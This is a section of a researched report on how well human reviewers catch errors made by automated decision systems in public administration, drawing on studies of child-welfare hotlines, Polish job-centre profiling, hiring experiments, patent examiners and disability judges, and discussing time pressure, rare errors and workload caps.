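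*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) compares software with the police officers and judges who have to interpret a policy as they apply it. Both meet situations that the policy's writers did not foresee. A person can rethink the criteria while working through such a case, whereas the algorithms the paper discusses could at best adjust theirs after a wrong decision. This contrast still holds for fixed rules and risk scores. It is less sharp for current language models, which can work out from the woman's letter that an empty field may mean danger.

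Officials generalise, as automated systems do. One who has seen 50 address fields left blank through carelessness will probably assume the next was too. Green (2021) doubted that people can do the checking governments ask of them, and argued that rules requiring human oversight let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause.

### Faulty scores at a child welfare hotline

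The best field evidence for human reviewers comes from an accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for calls to its child welfare hotline. Call workers decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. The score, from 1 to 20, reflects the likelihood that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or that someone will call about the child again. It draws on records of the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and behavioural health care. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the system labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

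The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family's history could disappear from the calculation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

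The workers often made the right choice despite a wrong score. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60 per cent of the cases where the true score was higher than the one shown, and in around 30 per cent of the rest. The results of those investigations supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

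Reviewers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They sent 66 per cent of all reports with the mandatory label for investigation, and still sent 57 per cent of those that had the label only because of a wrong score. When a score was inflated but below the highest range, they showed no clear tendency to discount it.

Missing an abused child is a far worse mistake for a call worker than ordering a needless visit, which may explain the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Reviewers may catch the errors that worry them most. If so, officials at a benefits agency concerned mainly with overpayment might be better at spotting wrongful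 grants than wrongful refusals.

The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the same model would have calculated with the right data. It therefore shows how workers coped with corrupted records, but provides little evidence about unusual cases, where the model had no way to represent a family's circumstances. The workers could also have coped without noticing that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the family's records themselves, so they may have given more weight to what they found there. They do not seem to have discovered the fault in the software.

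The data end in December 2017, and the workers studied had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired later would do as well. Nine years on, many of the people answering such calls have presumably always worked with a score.

### Job counsellors in Poland

Polish job centres used a simple rule-based scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". It had 24 questions, eight of which the software answered from existing records. About a third of people were put in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes and in practice usually meant they got no help at all.

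Counsellors could change the profile, but did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Counsellors clearly knew about the option, because 49.3 per cent had used it at least once. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a slightly higher early figure of just under 1 per cent.

The staff did not trust the system, despite this low rate. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44 per cent of local job centres said in a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent thought the system should change.

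Counsellors also noticed cases that did not fit. One question was what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and counsellors had to choose from 22 answers. The list included caring for children and a lack of experience, but not homelessness or a criminal record, although both came up repeatedly in interviews. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they handled such cases. Some ticked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition" for a homeless person whom employers would reject for having no address. Some asked further questions until they found a problem that was on the list, such as poor health. Others made sure the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score.

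The later article *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. The override statistics do not include these workarounds, so the 0.58 per cent figure understates how much judgement the counsellors used.

The government abolished the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the ruling rested on procedural data protection grounds and did not concern how well counsellors checked the results.

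### Following advice for some people and not for others

Reviewers may also follow a system's advice more readily when it matches their existing beliefs, such as a stereotype about an ethnic group. Researchers call this selective adherence. In an unusual case, a reviewer who finds a wrong result plausible has little reason to look for the fact that would disprove it.

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people follow predictions of teachers' performance that contradict other evidence about the same teachers. In the first, 605 participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped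 minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence, so the evidence for it in this series comes from members of the public. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits affair had made discrimination by algorithm a national scandal, and the researchers suspected that this had made them more careful. The experiment does not show whether they would have been as careful a few years earlier, or would be now.

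The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether people correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, unlike the "fair" version.

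Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the people they picked had done well. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair model, and a third had advice from the generic one. The researchers told the group using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the model rated one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to rely on a useful algorithm "algorithm aversion".

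The generic model still changed the outcome. Without AI the professionals favoured women, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. If advice raises an applicant's chance of being chosen from 50 to 55 per cent, it changes only one choice in 20, which nobody would notice in a single decision. But when the advice consistently favours the same group, the effect on applicants as a group adds up.

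Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their figures support a weaker claim, because personal preferences influenced the choices about as much without AI as with it. In the Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) says that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the results support this.

People's choices also mirrored the racial bias in AI suggestions in a University of Washington experiment, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five job candidates, four of whom were equally well qualified. The researchers simulated the AI suggestions to control the amount of bias, which they based on their 2024 study of three common AI systems.

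Neither hiring experiment involved public officials, and research on officials who check the work of language models has not kept pace with the technology. The older findings may not apply to these models. A language model can take account of a letter that a fixed form would have ignored, so it may correctly decide some unusual cases that the Polish system could not record. But when it is wrong, it can produce a fluent argument for the wrong result, which a reviewer may find more persuasive than a score alone.

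It also matters whether the reviewer is judging a fact or a forecast. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have studied automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, for example in cockpits and hospitals, where there is a fact to establish, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting. Judging whether a child is at risk, a teacher will do well or a jobseeker will find work is forecasting, while officials who decide on housing benefit have to establish facts, such as whether a woman lives in the council's area. These officials may therefore be more like pilots than like the participants in these experiments, and more prone to automation bias.

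### The reviewer sees what the form recorded

The hotline staff in Allegheny County heard the call, so they had information that did not come through the model. The professionals in the Commission's experiment saw only the six characteristics of each applicant that the generic model used, and could not phone anyone to ask for more. They could disagree with the model about how much a characteristic should count, but could not discover a fact it lacked. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people resist biased advice, but it does not test whether they recognise an unusual case.

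A file can also leave out the unusual fact, so that later readers never see it. If a Polish counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless man, a colleague who opened his file would see an ordinary jobseeker in a difficult market. The ministry advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and the possible answers from the people they interviewed, so the man could not correct the entry, and only the counsellor who made it could have noticed the mismatch. The man also had no right to appeal against the profile.

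Showing reviewers more of the inputs behind a result does not necessarily help. In Allegheny County, the tool displayed a score without its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that workers might have found the fault if they had seen the inputs, but might also have relied on them and stopped opening the original records, which would have led them to miss more children at risk.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

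People are worse at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search for certain objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Much of this effect seems to come from a change in what people expect. After many bags without any of the objects, they need stronger evidence before they say that one is there.

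Reading a claimant's file is different from scanning a picture, so these percentages don't estimate how often officials miss errors. But they do illustrate a drawback of more accurate software. Suppose an agency cuts its system's error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and its reviewers miss errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment.

| | 10% of results wrong | 1% of results wrong |
|---|---|---|
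| Wrong results per 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 16% | 30% |
| Wrong results that remain | 160 | 30 |

The more accurate system is preferable because it leaves 30 people with a wrong decision instead of 160. But the reviewer is almost twice as likely to miss each error it makes. The people it still gets wrong are also likely to have unusual cases, since developers tend to fix the common errors first.

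Errors in unusual cases are also harder to notice because reviewers, unlike Wolfe's volunteers, may not know what to look for. A reviewer who has never heard of a protected address would not know what an error involving one looks like.

Reviewers get practice at spotting common errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after they had repeatedly seen it make the same mistake. If a benefits system misreads every payslip from one large employer, officials soon learn to check those payslips. But officials who see an error only once in three years don't get enough practice to spot it the next time.

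### Overriding takes a reason, agreeing does not

Polish counsellors could accept a profile without explanation but had to type a justification to change it. A warning highlighted in green reminded them that the software recorded changes and that the ministry could inspect them. AlgorithmWatch names fear of supervisors and lack of time as two reasons why staff rarely overrode the system.

The ministry had no direct authority over the job centres, which had belonged to local government since 2000. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, it could influence them only by initiating legislation or developing the software they used. A reminder on every counsellor's screen was therefore one of its few ways to reach them.

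The ministry's handbook gave counsellors at least one reason to override an unemployed person's profile: they could change it if they sensed a discrepancy between the person's attitude and answers. Counsellors could therefore cite the handbook if they thought someone was lying, but had less to rely on if they thought the questionnaire had left something out.

Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent sure that a result is wrong. If she overrides it, she will be right four times out of five, but the fifth time, the mistake will have her name and her written reasons on it. A reviewer who mainly wants to stay out of trouble will agree with the system instead, because even though she will be wrong four times out of five, people will blame the software.

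Having to justify an override does not always have this effect. Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory investigations, and they still rejected about a third of them. Their employer did not expect them to always follow the score, and the supervisor they had to convince worked in the same service. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected such circumstances. Her study of the Polish system groups them into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

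Interviews with 13 of the professionals from the Commission's experiment suggest that private employers have similar problems. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI recommendation, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers cannot tell whether their overrides were right.

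### Spotting an unusual case and deciding it well

Let *s* be the share of wrong results in which the reviewer notices that something does not fit, *c* the share of those that the reviewer then changes, and *d* the share of changed results that are right. Leaving aside results that a reviewer changes by luck,

share of wrong results put right = *s* × *c* × *d*.

If reviewers notice 80 per cent of the problems, change the result in a quarter of those cases and get 90 per cent of the changes right, they correct 18 per cent of the errors. Training them to notice every problem would raise this only to 22.5 per cent. If they instead felt free to change three-quarters of the results they doubted, it would rise to 54 per cent. An agency that wants to improve its reviews therefore needs to know which of these three rates is low, but most studies do not measure them separately.

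| Study | Did people notice? | Did they depart from the system? | Did they decide well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline | Not measured separately | Measured | Partly measured, from what investigators found |
| Polish job centres | Described in interviews | Measured | Not measured |
| Dutch experiments on teachers | Not measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Commission experiment | Not measured | Measured | Partly measured, from how applicants performed |

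The Polish figures are most informative about *c*. The interviews suggest that *s* was reasonably high for homelessness, which a counsellor could hardly overlook, but the override rate shows that *c* was very low. In Allegheny County, the product of *s* and *c* was fairly high for scores that were too low. The evidence on *d* there covers only families that the county investigated, so it cannot show how many children were in danger in the cases that workers closed.

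Walter (2023) cites an online laboratory experiment by Biermann and others in which participants could not identify or improve incorrect algorithmic recommendations. However, the participants were not officials with years of experience in the field, and they had no claimant to question.

Reviewers who notice that the system is wrong may still decide badly. The Polish counsellors who put every homeless person in the third profile recognised that the questionnaire did not fit and set the score aside. But they sent people who obviously needed help to the group that received almost none. In override statistics, these decisions would count as humans correcting the system.

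An official reviewing the case of the woman with the protected address could also have one of the two skills without the other. The official may notice that her address field is empty while the rest of the form is complete, and correctly conclude that she is hiding something. But an official who has never dealt with a protected address may then refer her for a fraud investigation.

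## What does time pressure do to the review of unusual cases?

An official who has never come across a protected address can still find out why the woman left the field empty by phoning her or asking a colleague who knows more. That takes far longer than checking an ordinary form, and in an office with a fixed number of staff, it leaves less time for other cases.

An office with ten reviewers who each work six hours a day has 3,600 minutes of review time. If it reviews 600 cases, each gets an average of six minutes. If 30 of those cases are unusual and need 40 minutes each, they take 1,200 minutes, leaving a little over four minutes for each of the other 570. If 900 cases arrive the next day and 45 are unusual, the unusual cases need half the available time, leaving about two minutes for each of the others.

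Two minutes may not be enough even for an ordinary case. Reviewers who always spend four minutes on each ordinary case can review every case properly up to about 620 cases a day. Above that number, they quickly run out of time for the unusual ones.

| Cases per day | Unusual cases | Minutes per case if all get the same | Unusual cases that can get 40 minutes if ordinary ones get four |
|---|---|---|---|
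| 600 | 30 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 700 | 35 | 5.1 | 23 |
| 800 | 40 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 900 | 45 | 4.0 | 4 |

The workload rises by half, and the number of unusual cases that get a proper review falls from 30 to four.

A target of 60 cases in a six-hour day allows six minutes per case, which is 15 per cent of the time an unusual case needs. A target of 90 allows 10 per cent. Targets can also be unfair to reviewers, because unusual cases do not arrive evenly. A reviewer who gets six of them in one day and gives each 40 minutes has two hours left, enough for 30 ordinary cases, and finishes 24 short of the target of 60. A colleague who gets none meets the target in four hours. The first reviewer therefore looks slow in the office's figures. She could avoid this by leaving the unusual cases for the next day, but at the average rate of three a day she would have 15 of them by the end of the week, or ten hours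 of work.

The arithmetic leaves out the time reviewers need to recognise which cases require 40 minutes. When they are short of time, the step that would reveal that something does not fit is often the first they skip. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of child welfare, describes an assessment that caseworkers have to repeat every six months. To do it properly, they need to interview foster parents, relatives and teachers, but most have too many cases to feasibly interview anyone beyond the foster parents that often. If a teacher is the only person who knows something important about the child, the assessment will not include it.

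### A clock on the screen

Several experiments have tested how time pressure affects people who receive advice from software. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked members of the public to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, such as "migraine and low blood pressure: tranquillisers". The best medicine scored one point, an acceptable second-best half a point, and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent.

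Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got no recommendation. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a clock or with a countdown set to the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Those with the countdown could overrun it, but the numbers turned orange and then red.

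| | Average score: no clock / clock | Seconds per puzzle: no clock / clock | Faulty advice followed: no clock / clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

At the faster pace, people who saw the advice first followed faulty advice much more often. They could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16, and their average score hardly fell, presumably because they also followed good advice more readily and most of the advice was good. In a benefits office, good and faulty results go to different people, so a gain for the first group does not make up for the harm to the second.

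The 59 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because half of the faulty recommendations were for the second-best medicine, which someone in a hurry might sensibly accept. The participants also had all the relevant facts, so the experiment shows how people check a recommendation against information they have, but not whether they would look for missing information.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched time pressure on and off every five minutes and found that people who had worked under it stayed fast after it was removed. If officials behave the same way, an agency that speeds up its reviews to clear a backlog may find that they remain less thorough after the backlog is gone. A 20-minute puzzle session is weak evidence for this, but an agency could easily check its own records.

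### Time to disagree

Psychologists have long used anchoring to explain why people in a hurry follow advice. Someone who sees an answer first tends to start from it and adjust. Adjusting takes effort, and people stop once they reach something plausible. If this is right, more time should let them move further from a wrong answer.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested the effect of time pressure on 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction shown, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction for eight of the students, choosing cases in which the workers should have been able to spot the mistake.

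Participants rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. They rejected around 10 per cent of the other predictions however long they had, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree in general. The sample was small, which made the estimate of the effect uncertain, but its entire range was above zero.

The second experiment, with 479 people, is closer to the situation of an official who knows something the software does not. Rastogi and colleagues trained the AI on seven facts about each student but showed participants three more, including how many hours the student studied. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per student. The others saw the AI's prediction and had about 17.5 seconds per student on average. Some of them had the same amount of time for every student, and others had an amount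 that varied at random. Two groups had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident, and one of these was also told whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

All the groups ended up with almost the same overall accuracy, between 61 and 62 per cent. They differed in the cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong:

| | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
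| AI, same time for every student | 36.4% |
| AI, time varied at random | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure | 37.5% |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure, and participants knew this | 43.8% |

Extra time alone helped very little here. Among people given 25 seconds, those who saw the wrong prediction did far worse than those who saw no prediction. Knowing that the AI was unsure helped somewhat. Reviewers therefore seem to need time to reject a wrong result, but time is not enough, particularly if they have no reason to suspect that result.

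It also matters which cases get the extra time. A system with no information about protected addresses may conclude with high confidence that an empty field means no entitlement. An office that allocates review time according to that confidence would then give the woman's case only 10 seconds.

### When speed did little harm

The participants in both studies were members of the public, and experts might cope better. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

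A laboratory needs about 25 per cent tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI support, the experts followed the AI and moved their estimate to the other side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, which is about 7 per cent of all the estimates. The countdown made no difference to the number of right answers replaced with wrong ones, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it.

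However, the errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 errors in each group, the difference could be partly chance. The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were in a hurry, and more experienced experts relied on it less. Across all images, the experts were barely less accurate with the countdown than without it, and more accurate than when they had worked alone.

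Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a similar pattern when they showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants answered, learned what a facial recognition system had concluded, and answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Their final accuracy was 77.6 per cent after two seconds and 79.8 per cent after 10 seconds, so having five times as long to look made little difference once they had the system's help. They would have been more accurate if they had always agreed with the system.

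When the system was wrong, accuracy fell between the first and second answers by 44 per cent in the two-second condition, 45 per cent in the five-second condition and 31 per cent in the 10-second condition. The differences were not statistically significant, but Hua and colleagues had included only two system errors in each condition because they wanted the system to be as accurate as a real one. In such research generally, the more accurate the system, the fewer errors there are to study and the easier it is to conclude that haste does no harm.

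Time pressure may also have no effect until it becomes severe. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) found that accuracy began to decline at time limits ranging from eight seconds down to two. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) used infrequent mismatches, as at a border, and found that performance deteriorated when people had to average four seconds per decision. Performance also got worse as the session went on, because people became more inclined to answer "match". A reviewer may therefore judge the last 20 files of the day less accurately, even if the office allows enough time for each.

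Swaroop and colleagues, however, cite experiments by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider, probably because keeping their first answer was quicker than thinking about a second. What people do under time pressure seems to depend on which answer they already have.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

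Laboratory tasks last seconds and don't affect anyone's benefits. The best evidence from a real workplace comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention is new enough for a patent. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied whether examiners with less time grant more patents.

Comparing patent examiners who have less time with those who have more would not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the examiners with the least time are also the most senior. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), data on 1.4 million applications showed that examiners in a senior pay grade, GS-14, had a 29 per cent higher grant rate than those in the junior grade GS-7. Seniority could explain all of that difference, since senior examiners may be more generous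 or get different applications.

The two researchers therefore followed the same examiners through their careers. The patent office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion. Wasserman told the US Senate in *Responses to Questions for the Record* that each step up the pay scale cuts the hours for an application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. After five promotions, an examiner would have between 44 and 59 per cent of the original time. Comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotion removes the effect of any lasting differences in how strict examiners are.

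Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which could change their decisions. But experience builds up gradually, whereas the hours drop on the day of the promotion. In a comment to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) separated the two effects by also tracking grant rates as examiners gained experience within one grade, where their hours stayed the same. A promotion can still change other things at the same time, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work.

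After promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. In a 2014 version of the paper, Frakes and Wasserman explained why less time should lead to more grants. To refuse a patent, an examiner has to search for earlier inventions and build an argument from them. The argument that takes the most work is that the invention would have been obvious to someone in the field. An examiner who runs out of time before finding the evidence has no grounds for refusal and grants the patent.

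Most patent applicants are presumably happy with this, but time pressure may hurt a benefits claimant. If the software has refused her claim and the official needs evidence to reverse that decision, an official who runs out of time will leave the refusal in place.

### Judges with too many cases

Americans who disagree with a decision on their disability benefit can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. In 2007 the Social Security Administration set these judges a "goal" of "500–700 legally sufficient decisions each year", according to the directive quoted in the court's opinion in *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin*. This works out to two or three decisions per working day. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by the federal audit office, noted that the figure had stayed the same although case files had grown.

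Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, used judges' retirements to measure the effect of a heavier caseload. When a judge retires, the remaining judges each issue about 5 per cent more decisions for six months, or roughly one extra decision every two weeks for a judge who normally decides 500 cases a year. The appeal process let the researchers hold the mix of cases fixed, so the judges were not getting weaker claims than before.

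The share of decisions in the claimant's favour fell by 1 per cent. Over the whole sample, this suggests that about 16,600 people did not get a disability benefit they would otherwise have received. The study does not establish that these refusals were wrong. But the claimants' health did not depend on whether one of their judge's colleagues had retired, so at least some of them lost for a reason unrelated to their case.

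The judges' union alleged the reverse when it sued over the quota. It claimed that judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied, because this cleared cases faster, according to BenefitsPRO's *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (2013). The union had an interest in presenting the harm as a loss of public money. Both effects could exist if some judges saved time by granting claims and more did so by denying them. Shumway and Wilson's figure measures the net effect, and it deserves more weight than the union's allegation.

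Higher courts behave similarly. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government sped up its handling of deportation cases, and tens of thousands of immigration appeals went to two of the federal appeal courts. Their caseload rose by more than 40 per cent, while the other appeal courts were barely affected. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found that these two courts began to overturn lower courts less often in civil appeals unrelated to immigration, such as disputes over copyright or injuries.

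This is strong evidence, because the judges did not cause the surge and the immigration cases bypassed the lower courts whose rulings Huang studied. He also found a similar drop a few years earlier, when five of the 13 seats on one of the two courts were vacant. The formal standards of review had not changed. A person with a good civil appeal could apparently lose it because of how many deportation cases were waiting at the same court. Huang did not study the outcomes of the immigration appeals.

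In 2012 Israel lightened judges' caseloads in two of its six magistrate court districts by appointing six senior registrars. The districts were chosen for reasons unrelated to the judges' performance. Engel (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, sets out two rival predictions: judges might use the time to resolve their remaining cases better, or they might just work less. According to *Judging Fast or Slow*, the lighter load had a significant effect on the process for all litigants, and female and Arab plaintiffs benefited most. One explanation the study considers is implicit bias. If that is right, hurried judges rely more on assumptions about groups of people, which disadvantages anyone whose circumstances are not typical of their group.

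### Which way do hurried errors lean?

In these studies, people who were short of time moved towards a result somebody had already reached or the outcome that took the least work.

| Setting | Existing result | Outcome with the least work | Change when time was short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | None | Grant | More grants |
| US appeal courts | The lower court's ruling | Usually to uphold it | Fewer rulings overturned |
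| Disability benefit judges | Usually the agency's refusal | Disputed | Fewer awards |
| Alien medicine, advice first | The AI's recommendation | Accept it | More faulty advice followed |

In an office where software drafts the decision, accepting the draft is usually both the default and the least work, especially if officials have to write reasons only when they disagree. Officials will therefore probably err more often by accepting wrong drafts than by changing correct ones. This harms claimants if the system's errors are mostly wrong refusals, and taxpayers if they are mostly wrong grants.

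Time pressure can have a different effect in risk selection, where software flags claims for investigation. An official who agrees with a flag has to start an investigation, and closing the file may be quicker. A rushed official could therefore dismiss flags too easily, which would help fraudsters without harming honest claimants. But some agencies suspend payment as soon as a claim is flagged. The easiest thing for the official is then to do nothing, which leaves the claimant without money until someone has time to review her file.

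### Rushed and unusual at once

Reviewers find rare problems harder to spot, and people in a hurry follow wrong results more often. Unusual cases therefore seem likely to suffer most when time is short. This is an inference from separate findings, because none of these studies varied both the time available and how unusual the case was in a public office.

A few experiments come close to testing how time pressure affects the review of unusual cases. Fysh and Bindemann combined rare mismatches with changing time targets, but kept the mismatches equally rare throughout, so they could not tell whether time pressure harms accuracy more when mismatches are rarer. Rastogi and colleagues varied the time and separated the cases in which the AI was unsure. Swaroop and colleagues included easy and hard puzzles. Among people who tended to accept faulty advice, those under time pressure scored 55 per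 cent on hard puzzles when the advice came first, and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. But the hard puzzles only needed more steps, while an unusual case may need a fact that nobody has written down.

Time pressure could greatly reduce the number of errors corrected, because reviewers need time to notice a problem, change the result and find the right one. Suppose that unhurried reviewers notice 60 per cent of the wrong results in unusual cases, change half of those, and get 90 per cent of the changes right. They correct 27 per cent of the errors. If haste lowers the three rates to 40, 30 and 80 per cent, they correct fewer than 10 per cent. Lowering each rate by no more than 20 percentage points therefore eliminates nearly two-thirds of the corrections.

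The office might not notice that time pressure has made reviews of unusual cases less accurate. Suppose reviewers get 98 per cent of ordinary cases right at either speed, but their accuracy on unusual cases drops from 60 to 30 per cent when they are rushed. If one case in 20 is unusual, overall accuracy falls only from 96.1 to 94.6 per cent. That would pass as stable in a quality report, even though the number of wrong decisions in every 30 unusual cases has risen from 12 to 21. For the same reason, the experiments in which speed barely affected average accuracy are less reassuring than they first appear.

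Some evidence is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that an algorithmic tool reduced harm to children almost exclusively in complex referrals. One sign of complexity was a question mark or a word such as "unclear" in the workers' notes. The suggested explanation is that the tool condensed a large, disorganised family history, which left workers free to think about the harder parts of the decision. If so, software can save reviewers time as well as give them bad advice. However, the experiment did not vary how much time workers had, and making sense of a complicated history in the records is a different problem from finding a fact that is missing from them.

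Slow review also harms claimants. If the office with ten reviewers keeps reviewing 600 cases a day while 900 arrive, the queue grows by 6,000 in four weeks, and a new claimant waits two weeks longer for an answer. Most people in that queue have ordinary cases that a four-minute check would have settled.

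## Which changes make human review work better?

More reviewers would shorten the queue, but if they work as the existing ones do, they will miss the same unusual cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, has collected proposals for making reviewers more effective in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS first cautions that many systems have no instruction to hand atypical cases over to people, and that explanations cannot be assumed to help reviewers catch errors. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, a wrong recommendation that came with a simple explanation made their choice of antidepressant less accurate.

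In May 2026 the EDPS set out its advice in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The items include a maximum workload for each shift, planted errors and checks on a sample of logged decisions. The checklist is for self-assessment and is not a formal test of compliance. It includes no measurements of whether institutions that follow it make fewer mistakes.

### Limits on workload

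The US Social Security Administration set its disability judges a target of 500 to 700 decisions a year and, in 2013, capped them at 960 (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*). The cap works out to about four decisions per working day, so it can only have restrained the fastest judges.

A simple cap on the number of cases counts them all equally. An office could instead give one point for an ordinary case that takes four minutes and ten for an unusual one that takes 40, which makes a six-hour day worth 90 points. A reviewer who handles six unusual cases and 30 ordinary ones gets the same credit as a colleague who handles 90 ordinary ones. Reviewers would have to be able to raise the points after opening a file, because a case with an empty address field does not look difficult at first. Some would exaggerate the difficulty of their cases, so a supervisor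 would need to check a few files.

The main cost of a cap is staff. An office that receives 900 cases a day, 45 of them unusual, needs 5,220 minutes of review time, or 15 reviewers instead of ten. If the agency sets a cap without hiring the five more reviewers, claimants wait longer. The evidence for caps is indirect. In the timed experiments, people rejected more wrong results when they had more time, but the extra time helped little if they had no reason to suspect the result.

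### The reviewer's own answer first

An agency can hide the system's result until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a provisional decision. In the experiment with imaginary aliens, this made people under time pressure less likely to follow faulty advice, but they took about a third longer on each puzzle. The added time could be greater in an office, because the software saves little time for a reviewer who has to reach a decision alone first.

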